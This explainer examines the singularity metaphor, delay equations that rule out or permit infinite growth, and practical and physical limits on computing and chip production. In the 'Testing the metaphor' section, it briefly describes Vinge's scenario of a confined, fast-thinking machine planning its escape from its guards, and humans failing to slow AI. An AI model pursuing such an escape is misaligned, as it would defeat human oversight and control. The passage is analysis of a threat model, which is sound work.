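He also criticised a chart in Kurzweil's book that shows ever shorter gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. The chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale. Kelly argued that such a chart always seems to place the singularity in its maker's own time. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, the singularity appeared to have already arrived.

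Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension invalid because a straight line cannot be extended this way on a logarithmic time axis. But he agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single moment. He explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which light cannot escape. That boundary blocks the view without anything there having to be infinite.

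His better argument is that the same curve can have very different effects at different heights. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million in another three doublings, and this changed the world. The turning point came when the network became large compared with human society, not when the curve changed shape. An exponential trend in AI could have a similar turning point, for instance when machines do more research than people.

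Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola has a special date that is the same for every observer. A quantity that follows 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at T, and each doubling takes half of the time left until then. An observer can estimate T by adding twice the current doubling time to today's date. If growth is hyperbolic, this estimate stays the same from year to year. If growth is exponential with a doubling time of ten years, the estimated date is always twenty years away, as Kelly's title suggests.

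### Insiders and outsiders

Whether a change looks like a rupture also depends on the observer. Hutter calls the simulated people in his thought experiment "insiders" and the humans living at their usual speed "outsiders". If the insiders' whole world speeds up with them, they do not notice, but the outsiders soon cannot follow what is happening.

At first, the outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. If the insiders lived a million times as fast as the outsiders, a recording of one day would take about 2,700 years to watch at a normal pace. Eventually the recording equipment would also be too slow, and they could measure only rough properties of the machine, such as its heat.

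Hutter adds that the insiders would have good reason to compress their data. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, so the outsiders might see no sign of intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the insiders nor the outsiders experience one.

This applies to an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer. In an "outward" explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers and compete with people for resources. The outsiders would certainly notice that, even if they understood nothing the machines were doing.

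Kelly makes a similar point about insiders without using a simulation. He argues that the people who first acquired language probably noticed no sudden break, because they could recognise the change only after it had happened. In *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), Vinge agreed that anyone who became superhuman would be right to see the singularity as a horizon. He kept the stronger word "singularity" because he expected the change to be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

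Factories bring physical delays back into Hutter's scenario. He says real machines in the outside world must build the faster computers from the insiders' designs. To insiders who live a thousand times as fast as we do, a factory that takes a year to build seems to take a thousand years. As their speed approached infinity, the factory would seem to stop, although they would need its products to speed up further. Their speed can become infinite only if the factory also speeds up without limit or they learn to do without it.

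### Testing the metaphor

The metaphor combines claims that could be true or false independently of one another. Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For testing the metaphor, the following division is more useful:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
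|---|---|---|
| The future becomes unpredictable | Good forecasters do no better than simple guesses, even a year or two ahead | Forecasts stay about as accurate as before while machines surpass people |
| Growth jumps to a much higher rate | World output doubles within a few years, several times in a row | Output still doubles about every 20 years, long after machines can do most work |
| People lose control of the pace | Governments and companies try to slow AI down and fail | They agree on a slowdown and it holds |

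Unpredictability is the hardest of these to test, because people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Supporters would have to show that prediction was becoming harder. Smooth trends in computing power are no evidence for this, and Yudkowsky notes that the accelerating-change school uses them to argue that people can predict the future. Kurzweil can consistently predict how much computing power there will be while saying that its effects are difficult to foresee, but the evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

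A jump in growth is easier to check, provided that people agree on what to measure. Measuring tonnes of steel or units of electricity avoids Walsh's problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. But this test makes the singularity less special, because the industrial revolution would also qualify, as would the start of farming in Hanson's account of growth modes.

People could lose control of AI even if progress were slow. Vinge thought laws against advanced AI would fail because every advance in automation gives its owner such a large advantage, and slow progress would not remove that advantage. A fast-thinking machine would be harder to control, however. He imagined a confined machine that thinks a million times as fast as its guards, which would have about a year to plan its escape for every half minute of theirs. Slow factories and laboratories would give people more time to respond,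 but only if the machine needed what those facilities produce.

Critics complain that a metaphor cannot be refuted if it makes no numerical claim. Hanson, whom Michael Lorrey quotes in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), gave up trying to analyse Vinge's concept because it seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This criticism of the word is fair, but it is less fair to the people who use it, because Vinge and Kurzweil both also made predictions that can be proved wrong.

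Vinge expected that if no singularity was coming, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the necessary design work. Kurzweil calculates that by the early 2020s a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. The slowdown did not come when Vinge said it would, so this test did not refute his prediction of a singularity. The result is not evidence for infinite speed, however, because a steady doubling time means exponential growth, which stays finite at any given time.

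Vinge's deadline of 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2045 will provide further tests, but even if both pass uneventfully, their followers could choose later dates and keep the metaphor. Conversely, if AI made the future harder to predict, doubled the economy every year and escaped human control, people would have good reason to speak of a singularity, but they would be wrong to treat these changes as evidence that doubling times could shrink to zero.

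## Does a fixed delay rule out infinite speed?

Doubling times can shrink to zero by a definite date only if improvements take effect quickly enough. In the equations that predict infinite speed, each gain immediately speeds up the next. A fixed delay, however short, rules out infinite speed, but only if the delay affects all the feedback that could cause it.

### The same loop with and without a delay

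Take the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = x², starting from x = 2. Its solution is x = 1/(0.5 − t), which is infinite at t = 0.5. Now suppose that each gain takes one unit of time to have any effect:

dx/dt = x(t − 1)²

Here x(t − 1) means the value of x one unit of time earlier, and x was 2 at all times up to t = 0. From t = 0 to t = 1, the equation looks back to a period when x was 2. The slope is therefore 2² = 4 throughout, and x rises in a straight line from 2 to 6. From t = 1 to t = 2, the equation looks back at that straight line and squares it. This adds (6³ − 2³)/12, or 17.3, and brings x to 23.3. Each later interval uses the values from the one before:

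| Time t | x | Doubling time at the pace of that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 192 | 0.24 |
| 4 | about 7,300 | 0.14 |
| 5 | about 5.6 million | 0.07 |

This curve never becomes infinite, because its slope in each interval depends only on values from the previous one. If those values are finite, so is the slope, and the curve rises by a finite amount over the interval. The same reasoning works if the feedback is a cube or an exponential instead of a square, and if the delay is only a microsecond.

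Growth is still faster than exponential. The doubling time drops below the delay by t = 2 and then roughly halves with every unit of time. A delay floor therefore prevents the doubling time from reaching zero on a definite date, but it does not impose a minimum doubling time.

A short delay would also be hard to notice in advance. With a delay of 0.001 instead of 1, x reaches 100 at about t = 0.498, compared with 0.490 without any delay. Historical data are therefore a poor guide to whether a floor exists. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, analysed six long-run trends in information storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and rejected steady exponential growth in all of them. More often than not, a hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. A hyperbolic loop with a fixed delay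 eventually grows roughly like a double exponential, but a delay of a few days would barely have affected these trends, because the technologies took far longer than that to double. Nagy and colleagues, like Ord, do not take the infinity literally.

### Why efficiency matters less as growth speeds up

Binder's work on automated industry includes a simpler model that puts a number on the cost of delay. An economy has one kind of capital, K, which produces new capital at a rate of a per year. If a = 1, a machine makes its own equivalent in a year. Everything the economy makes goes into new machines, but these take τ years to build:

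dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

Suppose the economy grows at a steady rate g, so that K follows e^(gt). Putting this into the equation gives

g = a·e^(−gτ).

The last factor appears because the machines that start work today come from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. To find g, multiply both sides by τ·e^(gτ), which gives (gτ)·e^(gτ) = aτ. The Lambert W function solves equations of this form. W(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z, so

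g = W(aτ)/τ.

*Time response of a scalar dynamical system with multiple delays* (2016) traces the function to Lambert and Euler in the 1700s. If complex numbers are allowed, the function has infinitely many values for each z. In *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026), each value gives a possible pattern of growth or decay for a system with one common delay. In Binder's model, the real value used here gives the fastest growth, so it dominates in the long run. The other values describe waves, such as the echo of an early building boom.

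With a construction time of half a year, the results are:

| a (per year) | Doubling time without delay | g with delay (per year) | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.7 | 95 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 5.7 | 44 days |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 9.3 | 27 days |

A thousandfold gain in efficiency makes growth only about 13 times as fast. In the last row, the economy doubles almost seven times while a machine is under construction. This is possible because each finished machine pays for a great many new ones. For the economy to double every day with the same half-year delay, *a* would have to be about 10^57.

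The delay gradually becomes the main limit on growth as a increases. At a = 1, doubling the efficiency raises growth by 61%, while halving the construction time raises it by only 16%. At a = 1,000, doubling the efficiency raises growth by 12%, and halving the construction time raises it by 76%. A small percentage improvement in efficiency raises growth as much as the same percentage cut in construction time when gτ = 1. For a half-year delay, this means a doubling time of about four months, which is the fast end of the range Binder estimates for existing production methods.

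The model holds the parameter *a* constant, so it produces exponential growth with or without the delay. If *a* increased as the economy gained experience, the outcome would depend on whether that improvement also had to wait for new machines.

### How infinity can come back

A loop can still reach infinity if its delays shrink fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's series of halving times. If the first generation of machines takes two years and each later generation takes 10% less time than the one before, all the delays add up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 years. Delays that merely approach zero are not enough. The waits between Kurzweil's blocks of progress also approach zero, but their sum has no upper limit.

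Mathematicians use the same test for growth equations in general. *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations* (Appleby and Patterson, 2017) describes a standard proof that uses the times when a quantity has grown tenfold, a hundredfold, a thousandfold and so on. If the gaps between these times have a finite sum, the quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

A minimum delay changes only the end of such a series. If no generation can take less than a day, the shrinking delays reach that limit after 63 generations, when 19.97 of the 20 years have passed. The next ten days then have time for only nine more generations, instead of the infinitely many that would fit without the limit. If each generation doubled computing speed, the speed would from then on double 365 times a year, which is finite but still extraordinary.

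A long average delay does not rule out infinite speed the way a minimum delay can. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies growth that depends on a weighted average of all past values, with exponentially less weight on older ones. In one of the equations, the growth rate is this average raised to a power p. For any p above 1, the quantity becomes infinite in finite time, however long the average delay.

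With p = 2, an average delay of 1 and the same starting value of 2, the model reaches infinity at about t = 2.4, compared with 0.5 without delay. A *fixed* delay of 1 would have prevented this altogether. Infinite speed remains possible here because a small part of the feedback returns almost immediately. If the average delay is a year, 1% of the feedback returns within four days, and as growth accelerates this 1% becomes enough to sustain it. Whether infinite speed is possible therefore depends on the shortest time in which any investment can yield returns, and an industry's average construction time is only weak evidence against it.

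*Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) extended this work to a broad class of growth laws. The term "memory-induced blow-up" in both titles refers to a comparison between an equation with delayed feedback and one without that feedback. Compared with immediate feedback of the same strength, as in the example above, the delay postpones the blow-up, although the term can suggest that delay makes growth faster.

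**Bypass loops.** A second, faster loop can also go around the delay. Add a weak immediate effect to the equation from the start of this section:

dx/dt = x(t − 1)² + 0.01·x(t)²

The delayed loop alone never reaches infinity, and the immediate loop alone would take until t = 50. Together they reach infinity at about t = 3.2, because the delayed loop quickly raises x to a level from which the immediate loop can soon drive it to infinity. Appleby and Patterson prove a more general version of this for growth driven by the whole past. If some feedback returns without delay, whether x becomes infinite depends only on how steeply the feedback rises with x, while the size of the immediate share affects when it happens.

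The economic model in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) shows what a bypass might look like. In the model, better technology raises output, output becomes capital, and capital funds research that improves technology. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date if r + α is above 1, where r is the returns to research and α measures how strongly output depends on capital. For example, r = 0.7 and α = 0.4 meet this condition because they add up to 1.1.

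Suppose capital takes at least a month to build. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, as the model normally assumes, this delay is enough to keep growth finite, because research cannot speed up without limit until more capital arrives. But if the researchers are AIs, and better software lets existing computers do more research at once, software can improve itself on a fixed stock of computers. If r is above 1, it then reaches infinity without new capital. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this software loop from those that need new chips or factories. A minimum construction time for factories would not rule out infinite speed in the software loop, but a minimum time for training or testing software would.

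A delay can make growth become infinite if it affects the process that limits growth. Suppose a quantity follows dx/dt = x² − x³, where the x³ term limits growth. The quantity has been steady at 1 when a shock suddenly lifts it to 2. Without a delay, x falls back towards 1. If the x³ term instead uses the value of x from one unit of time earlier, it stays at 1 just after the shock, so x follows dx/dt = x² − 1 and becomes infinite 0.55 units of time after the shock. Eremin, Ishiwata and colleagues (2018), in *Delay-induced blow-up in a planar oscillation model*, found a similar effect in a model of oscillations, which stayed finite until they added a constant delay.

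To rule out infinite speed, a delay floor must therefore lie on every self-reinforcing loop that could reach infinity. Some immediate feedback is harmless. In dx/dt = x(t)·x(t − 1), for example, the current value of x has an immediate effect, but its percentage growth rate depends only on its value one time unit earlier, so x stays finite at every date. Immediate feedback can produce infinite speed when its total effect is stronger than proportional, as with the small squared term in the bypass example.

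### Kapitza's human time constant

Kapitza used a time constant in a different way, to correct the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted to world population. On a hyperbola, the yearly increase is C/(T − t)², where T is the date at which population becomes infinite and C is a constant. Kapitza (1996) added a fixed time τ:

dN/dt = C/((T − t)² + τ²)

The extra term keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Far from T, it hardly matters and the curve looks like the old hyperbola. The yearly increase peaks at C/τ² at T, then falls, and population levels off at πC/τ. With Kapitza's preferred values of C = 186 billion, T = 2007 and τ = 42 years, the increase peaks at about 105 million people a year and population approaches 14 billion. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, describes τ as the lifespan of a generation.

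The plateau in Kapitza's model is built into its equation, so the model isn't evidence that human lifespans turn an infinity into a plateau. Growth in the equation depends on the calendar date, and no term represents children growing up and having children of their own. If today's growth instead depended on the square of the population 42 years ago, population would keep growing faster than exponentially, like x in the first table. A delay removes the infinity, but growth levels off only if something else slows it, such as falling birth rates.

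The formula has also done poorly against data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that the yearly increase should peak on the date at which the earlier hyperbola reaches infinity. His fit puts that date at 2030, whereas Kapitza put the peak first at 2007 and later at 2000. Yakovenko proposes a different correction:

N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²)

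Yakovenko compares the human lifespan to the small scale at which the regular patterns of turbulence break down. In his formula, with τ = 32 years and T = 2030, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations projection of 8.3 billion for 2026 is already above that peak, although he fitted slightly lower World Bank figures. The two formulas use similar time constants, but one levels off at 14 billion and the other declines steeply. The length of a human generation is therefore not enough to predict what happens instead of infinite growth.

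### Caps on power and bandwidth

Capping resources might seem to be another way to prevent infinite speed, since a data centre can use only so much electricity. Jafari and colleagues examine this in a model of self-improving AI. They write the speed of improvement as at most

dI/dt = Φ(I)·φ.

I is the AI's capability, and Φ(I) describes how strongly greater capability speeds up further improvement. The other factor, φ, is the rate at which the hardware can process information for learning. Usable power, input/output bandwidth, or memory bandwidth sets this rate, whichever is scarcest. Power limits it because erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy.

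A ceiling on φ doesn't change the basic rule that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the feedback is stronger than proportional. With Φ(I) = I², a starting value of 1 and φ capped at 0.1 per year, capability can become infinite in ten years. Halving the power would halve φ and extend this to twenty years. Jafari and colleagues accordingly find that improvements in algorithms alone can produce infinite growth "even with frozen resources".

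For this to happen, each unit of processing would have to yield ever more improvement, without limit. That is hard to believe given how they measure capability. Their score rises as an AI's errors on a set of tests fall towards the lowest possible level. If that level is a true minimum, the score has a maximum, although its rate of change could still become infinite in the equations.

Their model does include a delay for new hardware. Orders join a backlog, and a fixed fraction of the backlog arrives in each period. Even if the average wait is a year, a little of each order arrives almost at once, as in Ichida's averages. Their basic equations also let the time between improvements shrink to zero. The model can therefore be used to show how limited power or money affects growth, but not to test a delay floor, because it doesn't contain one.

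Most of these models also reduce progress to one or two smoothly growing quantities. Real projects have many steps, some of which can run in parallel, and the shortest possible times for these steps are unknown. The delay equations put no limit on size. In the first example, with a delay of one year, x would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, by the ninth year. The economy or machine being modeled would run out of matter long before then, even though x never reaches infinity in the equation.

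## How far has computing escaped physical delay?

The delay equations do not show how short a real delay can become. Computing gives the most reason to hope that delays can keep shrinking. Since about 1940, engineers have made the basic switch inside a computer roughly a billion times faster, and no machine with heavy moving parts has improved nearly as much.

### Switches without moving parts

A computer works by turning switches on and off, so it cannot run faster than its switches do. Some of the first computers used relays, in which an electromagnet pulls a metal contact into place, which takes milliseconds. Konrad Zuse's Z3, completed in 1941, had 2,600 relays and ran at 5 to 10 cycles a second, so a single addition took most of a second.

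In a valve, or vacuum tube, a small voltage on a wire grid stops or releases a stream of electrons. Valves were much faster than relays because they had no moving parts (University of Pennsylvania, *The Vacuum Tube is a Very Fast Switch*). Transistors do the same job inside a solid piece of semiconductor, and integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip. The times below are typical values, since each kind of switch improved while it was in use.

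| Switch | In computers from | What moves | Typical switching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | about 1940 | a metal contact | 1 to 10 milliseconds |
| Valve | 1940s | electrons crossing a few millimetres of vacuum | about 1 microsecond |
| Separate transistors | 1950s | electrons in a thin layer of semiconductor | 1 microsecond at first, about 10 nanoseconds by the early 1960s |
| Early integrated circuits | 1960s | electrons crossing some micrometres | 1 to 10 nanoseconds |
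| Current integrated circuits | 2020s | electrons crossing some tens of nanometres | a few picoseconds |

A relay's contact weighs perhaps a gram, about 10^27 times as much as an electron. Engineers could not have sped up the contact by much, because moving a mass the same distance in a thousandth of the time takes a million times the energy. They first replaced the moving contact with electrons, then spent decades shortening the distance the electrons travel. A smaller transistor switches faster partly because its electrons have less far to go and partly because it takes less charge to turn on.

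The history therefore suggests that redesign can remove a delay that looks fundamental. An engineer in 1940 who correctly calculated the maximum speed of a relay, and assumed the same limit applied to computers, would have greatly underestimated them, because later computers replaced relays with vacuum tubes and then transistors.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets how many steps the processor can take one after another in a second. Between 1985 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips rose from 16 million to 3.8 billion cycles a second (3.8 gigahertz), doubling about every two and a half years. Twenty years later, the fastest had reached 6.2 gigahertz, less than double the 2004 speed.

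The obstacle is heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = a·C·V²·f.

Here C is the chip's capacitance, which measures how much charge its transistors and wires hold at a given voltage. V is the voltage, f is the clock speed, and a is the share of the chip that switches in each cycle. Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, which let them raise the clock speed without making the chip hotter. This stopped working well below about one volt, because transistors at such low voltages leak current even when off.

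A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If the two rise in proportion, power increases with the cube of the clock speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, already draws up to 700 watts, mostly in a piece of silicon less than three centimetres across. Cooling it at eight times that power would be uneconomical.

Distance also causes delay. Light travels only 6 centimetres during one cycle at 5 gigahertz, so a processor cannot get an answer within the same cycle from anything more than 3 centimetres away. Electrical signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower than light. Sandberg points out that optical fibres already carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light, so long-distance delays cannot shrink much further. A message to a data centre 100 kilometres away and back takes about a millisecond, or nearly five million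 cycles of a 5-gigahertz processor. Fibres can still carry far more data than they do now, but the first bit will not arrive much earlier.

### Doing more at once and finishing sooner

Since clock speeds stalled, most of the growth in computing has come from doing more things at once. This helps only if the work can be split up. Sandberg gives the example of adding a long list of numbers. One processor needs 999,999 additions, one after another, to sum a million numbers. With half a million processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds no matter how many more processors are added.

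Other calculations can barely be split among processors. To predict the paths of three stars that pull on one another, a computer has to calculate their positions at one moment before it can calculate them at the next. However many processors it uses, a calculation can't finish faster than its longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n processors speed up the whole by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/n). With s = 1%, a thousand processors make the work 91 times as fast, and a million make it just under 100 times as fast.

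Better algorithms can shorten the chain of steps a computation requires. The fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into its frequencies, cut the work for a million data points from about a trillion steps to about twenty million. Sandberg cites an estimate that better algorithms have typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, though nobody can predict the next such idea. But some tasks have a proven minimum number of steps. For example, sorting a list of N items by comparing them takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N·log N.

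Yudkowsky's series of halving times assumes that researchers *think* twice as fast after each doubling. Hardware that instead runs twice as many researchers at the old speed better fits Solomonoff's growing research community, but doubling that community does not make any single chain of reasoning finish sooner.

AI models show both effects. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 chip can perform up to 2 × 10^15 arithmetic operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). It therefore has to do about 600 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. Writing text for a single user takes only one or two, so the chip spends most of its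 time waiting for data from memory.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Reading them once takes 21 milliseconds, which allows about 48 tokens a second. The same chip can serve many users during each reading, but this doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. Splitting the model among eight chips cuts the reading time to 2.6 milliseconds. The chips then have to combine their results, typically twice in each of the model's 80 or so layers. At about 10 microseconds per exchange, this adds 1.6 milliseconds, so eight chips are only five times as fast as one. If a thousand chips could combine their results just as quickly, they would still be no more than 13 times as fast as one.

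Memory has improved far less than arithmetic. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by a venture capital firm, estimates that over two decades peak computing speed grew about 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold. A forecast based on peak speed alone will therefore overstate how much faster an AI can think.

### The shortest possible training run

In the software loop, any minimum delay would have to come from training or testing, and researchers have worked out a minimum time for training.

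Training proceeds in batches of text. Each batch has to wait for the previous one, because the model changes in between, and within a batch the model's layers have to work in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model each layer as two multiplications of large tables of numbers, which the computer performs once on the way forward and revisits on the way back. A model with L layers then takes 4L such steps in sequence per batch. If the model has N parameters, it needs about 20N tokens of text by a common rule of thumb, or 20N/b batches of b tokens each. With a minimum time t for each step, the training run takes at least

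T = 4L · t · 20N/b.

They use 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a minimum of 9 microseconds, about half of it from overheads inside the chip and half from the network. A run of this kind needs about 120N² arithmetic operations in total. Putting these values into the formula gives the following minimum times, however many chips the company buys:

| Operations in the training run | Shortest possible duration |
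|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.6 hours |
| 10^28 | 1.9 days |
| 10^30 | 19 days |
| 10^31 | 60 days |

The largest training runs in 2024 used about 10^26 operations and took months, so this limit did not make them slow. Finishing one in 4.6 hours would require at least six million H100s running at half their peak speed. In practice it would require far more, because the chips would spend most of the time waiting for one another. Moving data between chips becomes a serious problem before runs reach the limit, at around 10^28 operations for a three-month run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected that if the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, they would reach that size in about three years and the absolute limit, near 10^31 operations, in about seven.

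The minimum comes from present methods rather than from physics. Larger batches or models with fewer but wider layers would shorten it proportionally. Cutting the 9 microseconds to less than one would allow runs a hundred times as large in the same time, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like today's connections between chips could do better than that. Their estimates of run size could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. An AI could also improve itself through small adjustments that need no full training run, which would make the relevant delay much shorter.

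A shortage of new text would instead increase the number of sequential steps. Models would have to train on the same text many times, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that models trained this way learn better from smaller batches, which means more steps in sequence. The experiments covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Extended to a model of 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, the trend implies about 214 passes through the text and 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, training would take 22.6 years on only 6,144 chips.

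Using eight times as many chips to speed up each step would make this hypothetical run 3.75 times as fast, but it would still take six years, and adding chips beyond that would not help. Min calls the example illustrative because it is so far beyond the experiments. Companies would use larger batches and accept a slightly worse model rather than wait that long. But the example shows how time can limit a project that has more chips than it can use.

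### Making computers is still slow

The electrons in a chip move in picoseconds, but making the chip is ordinary manufacturing, with furnaces, chemicals and robots that carry silicon wafers from one machine to the next. Making an advanced processor takes more than a thousand steps, which build up some 80 patterned layers one after another. Each layer takes a little over a day, so the whole process takes at least three months.

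The wafer spends much of that time waiting for a machine. Factories can often get an urgent wafer through in about half the usual time by letting it jump the queue, though they cannot do this for every wafer. The physical steps vary in length. Exposing a wafer to a pattern of light takes less than a minute, while growing a film in a furnace can take hours.

Chips also need buildings, power and the machines that make them. Typical times in the mid-2020s are:

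| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Advanced processor, from blank wafer to finished chip | 3 to 5 months |
| Fast memory for AI chips, from wafer to packaged product | about 6 months |
| Advanced lithography machine, from order to delivery | 12 to 18 months |
| Large data centre | 1 to 3 years |
| Large power transformer, from order to delivery | 2 to 3 years |
| Chip factory, from first digging to volume production | 2 to 4 years |
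| Large gas turbine, from order to delivery | 3 to 7 years |

Lithography machines print the patterns on the wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips need, and installing the newest model takes about 250 engineers six months. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

Several of these delays come from order backlogs rather than physical limits. A gas turbine takes less than five years to build, but in 2025 the few manufacturers had sold their output years ahead. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024 after 122 days of work, by using an existing factory building and bringing in its own generators. According to Epoch AI, the site's computing power doubled within another five and a half months. Most of the delays in the table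 could therefore fall a lot before reaching a physical minimum, though nobody knows how far.

### How chip supply outran the factories

The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than these lead times might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It also finds that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both doubling times are far shorter than the time it takes to build a chip factory.

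One reason is that the factories already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chip factories can easily switch to new designs, so companies moved capacity to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or ten doublings in about four and a half years.

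Switching the world's advanced chip production to AI chips can increase their supply only until all of it has switched. If AI chips take up 5% of that production and their share doubles every nine months, it reaches 100% in a little over three years, about as long as it takes to build a factory. After that, growth has to come from better chips and from new factories started years earlier. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that about 20 million AI chips are in use and that the number could reach 200 million by the end of 2028. Any new factory that contributes much to that total has to be under construction already.

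The doubling time has also lengthened. Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold a year in 2023, doubling every four and a half months, but have grown 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but cannot rule out chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A feedback loop approaching infinite speed would need doubling times that keep getting shorter. But the 2023 surge followed a sudden rise in demand, so the later slowdown is weak evidence of what AI-designed chips might do.

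Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster than raw computing power. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that all chips sold up to mid-2026 could together handle 4.6 times as much of this work as those sold up to a year earlier, while their total peak arithmetic speed rose only 2.6-fold. Agents reread very long records of what they have done so far, so they depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, both of which improved in the newer chips.

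Part of this gain will not repeat. A Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as its older H200, but the next chip, the VR200, should do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. The figures also assume ideal software. In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of its calculated capacity.

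Power and money may limit computing growth before factories do. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. Their performance per watt therefore rose only about 26% a year, and most of the growth came from building bigger machines, which require more transformers and turbines.

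### The ultimate limits of computation

Even perfect factories could not make computers infinitely fast, because the laws of physics limit computation itself. The best-known limit concerns energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) notes that computers in practice waste orders of magnitude more energy than this.

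An H100 at full speed uses about as much energy per arithmetic operation as Landauer's limit requires for erasing 120 million bits. If each operation erases a few thousand bits, efficiency could still double about 15 times before reaching that limit. Landauer's limit restricts how many bits a given power supply can erase per second, but it does not set a minimum time for a computing step. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could avoid the limit.

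Quantum physics sets a minimum time for a system to change state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) to move between two fully distinguishable states, where h is Planck's constant. More energy allows faster changes, but only infinite energy would reduce the time to zero. The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had reached a similar result in the 1960s by combining quantum theory with Einstein's E = mc². His limit, mc²/h, is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter.

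In 2000, MIT physicist Seth Lloyd used the newer theorem to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Putting E = mc² into 4E/h gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. To reach that speed, the machine would have to turn all of its mass into usable energy, and Sandberg compares its contents to a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. It would hold about 10^31 bits, so each bit could change about 5 × 10^19 times a second. Each bit would change about 20 billion times while light crossed the machine, so even this computer would mostly run a huge number of separate calculations that rarely exchange information.

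Ordinary matter has a much lower limit. Sandberg puts it at about 10^15 changes a second for molecules, since faster switching would take more energy than their bonds can withstand. The table compares these limits with current chips. It assumes an H100 with its mounting weighs about a kilogram and counts each of its arithmetic operations as one operation, which could shift the last row by about ten doublings.

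| What improves | Now | Limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second in one chain, using molecules | 5 × 10^9 | 10^15 | about 18 |
| Operations per second per kilogram, using any physics | 2 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 118 |

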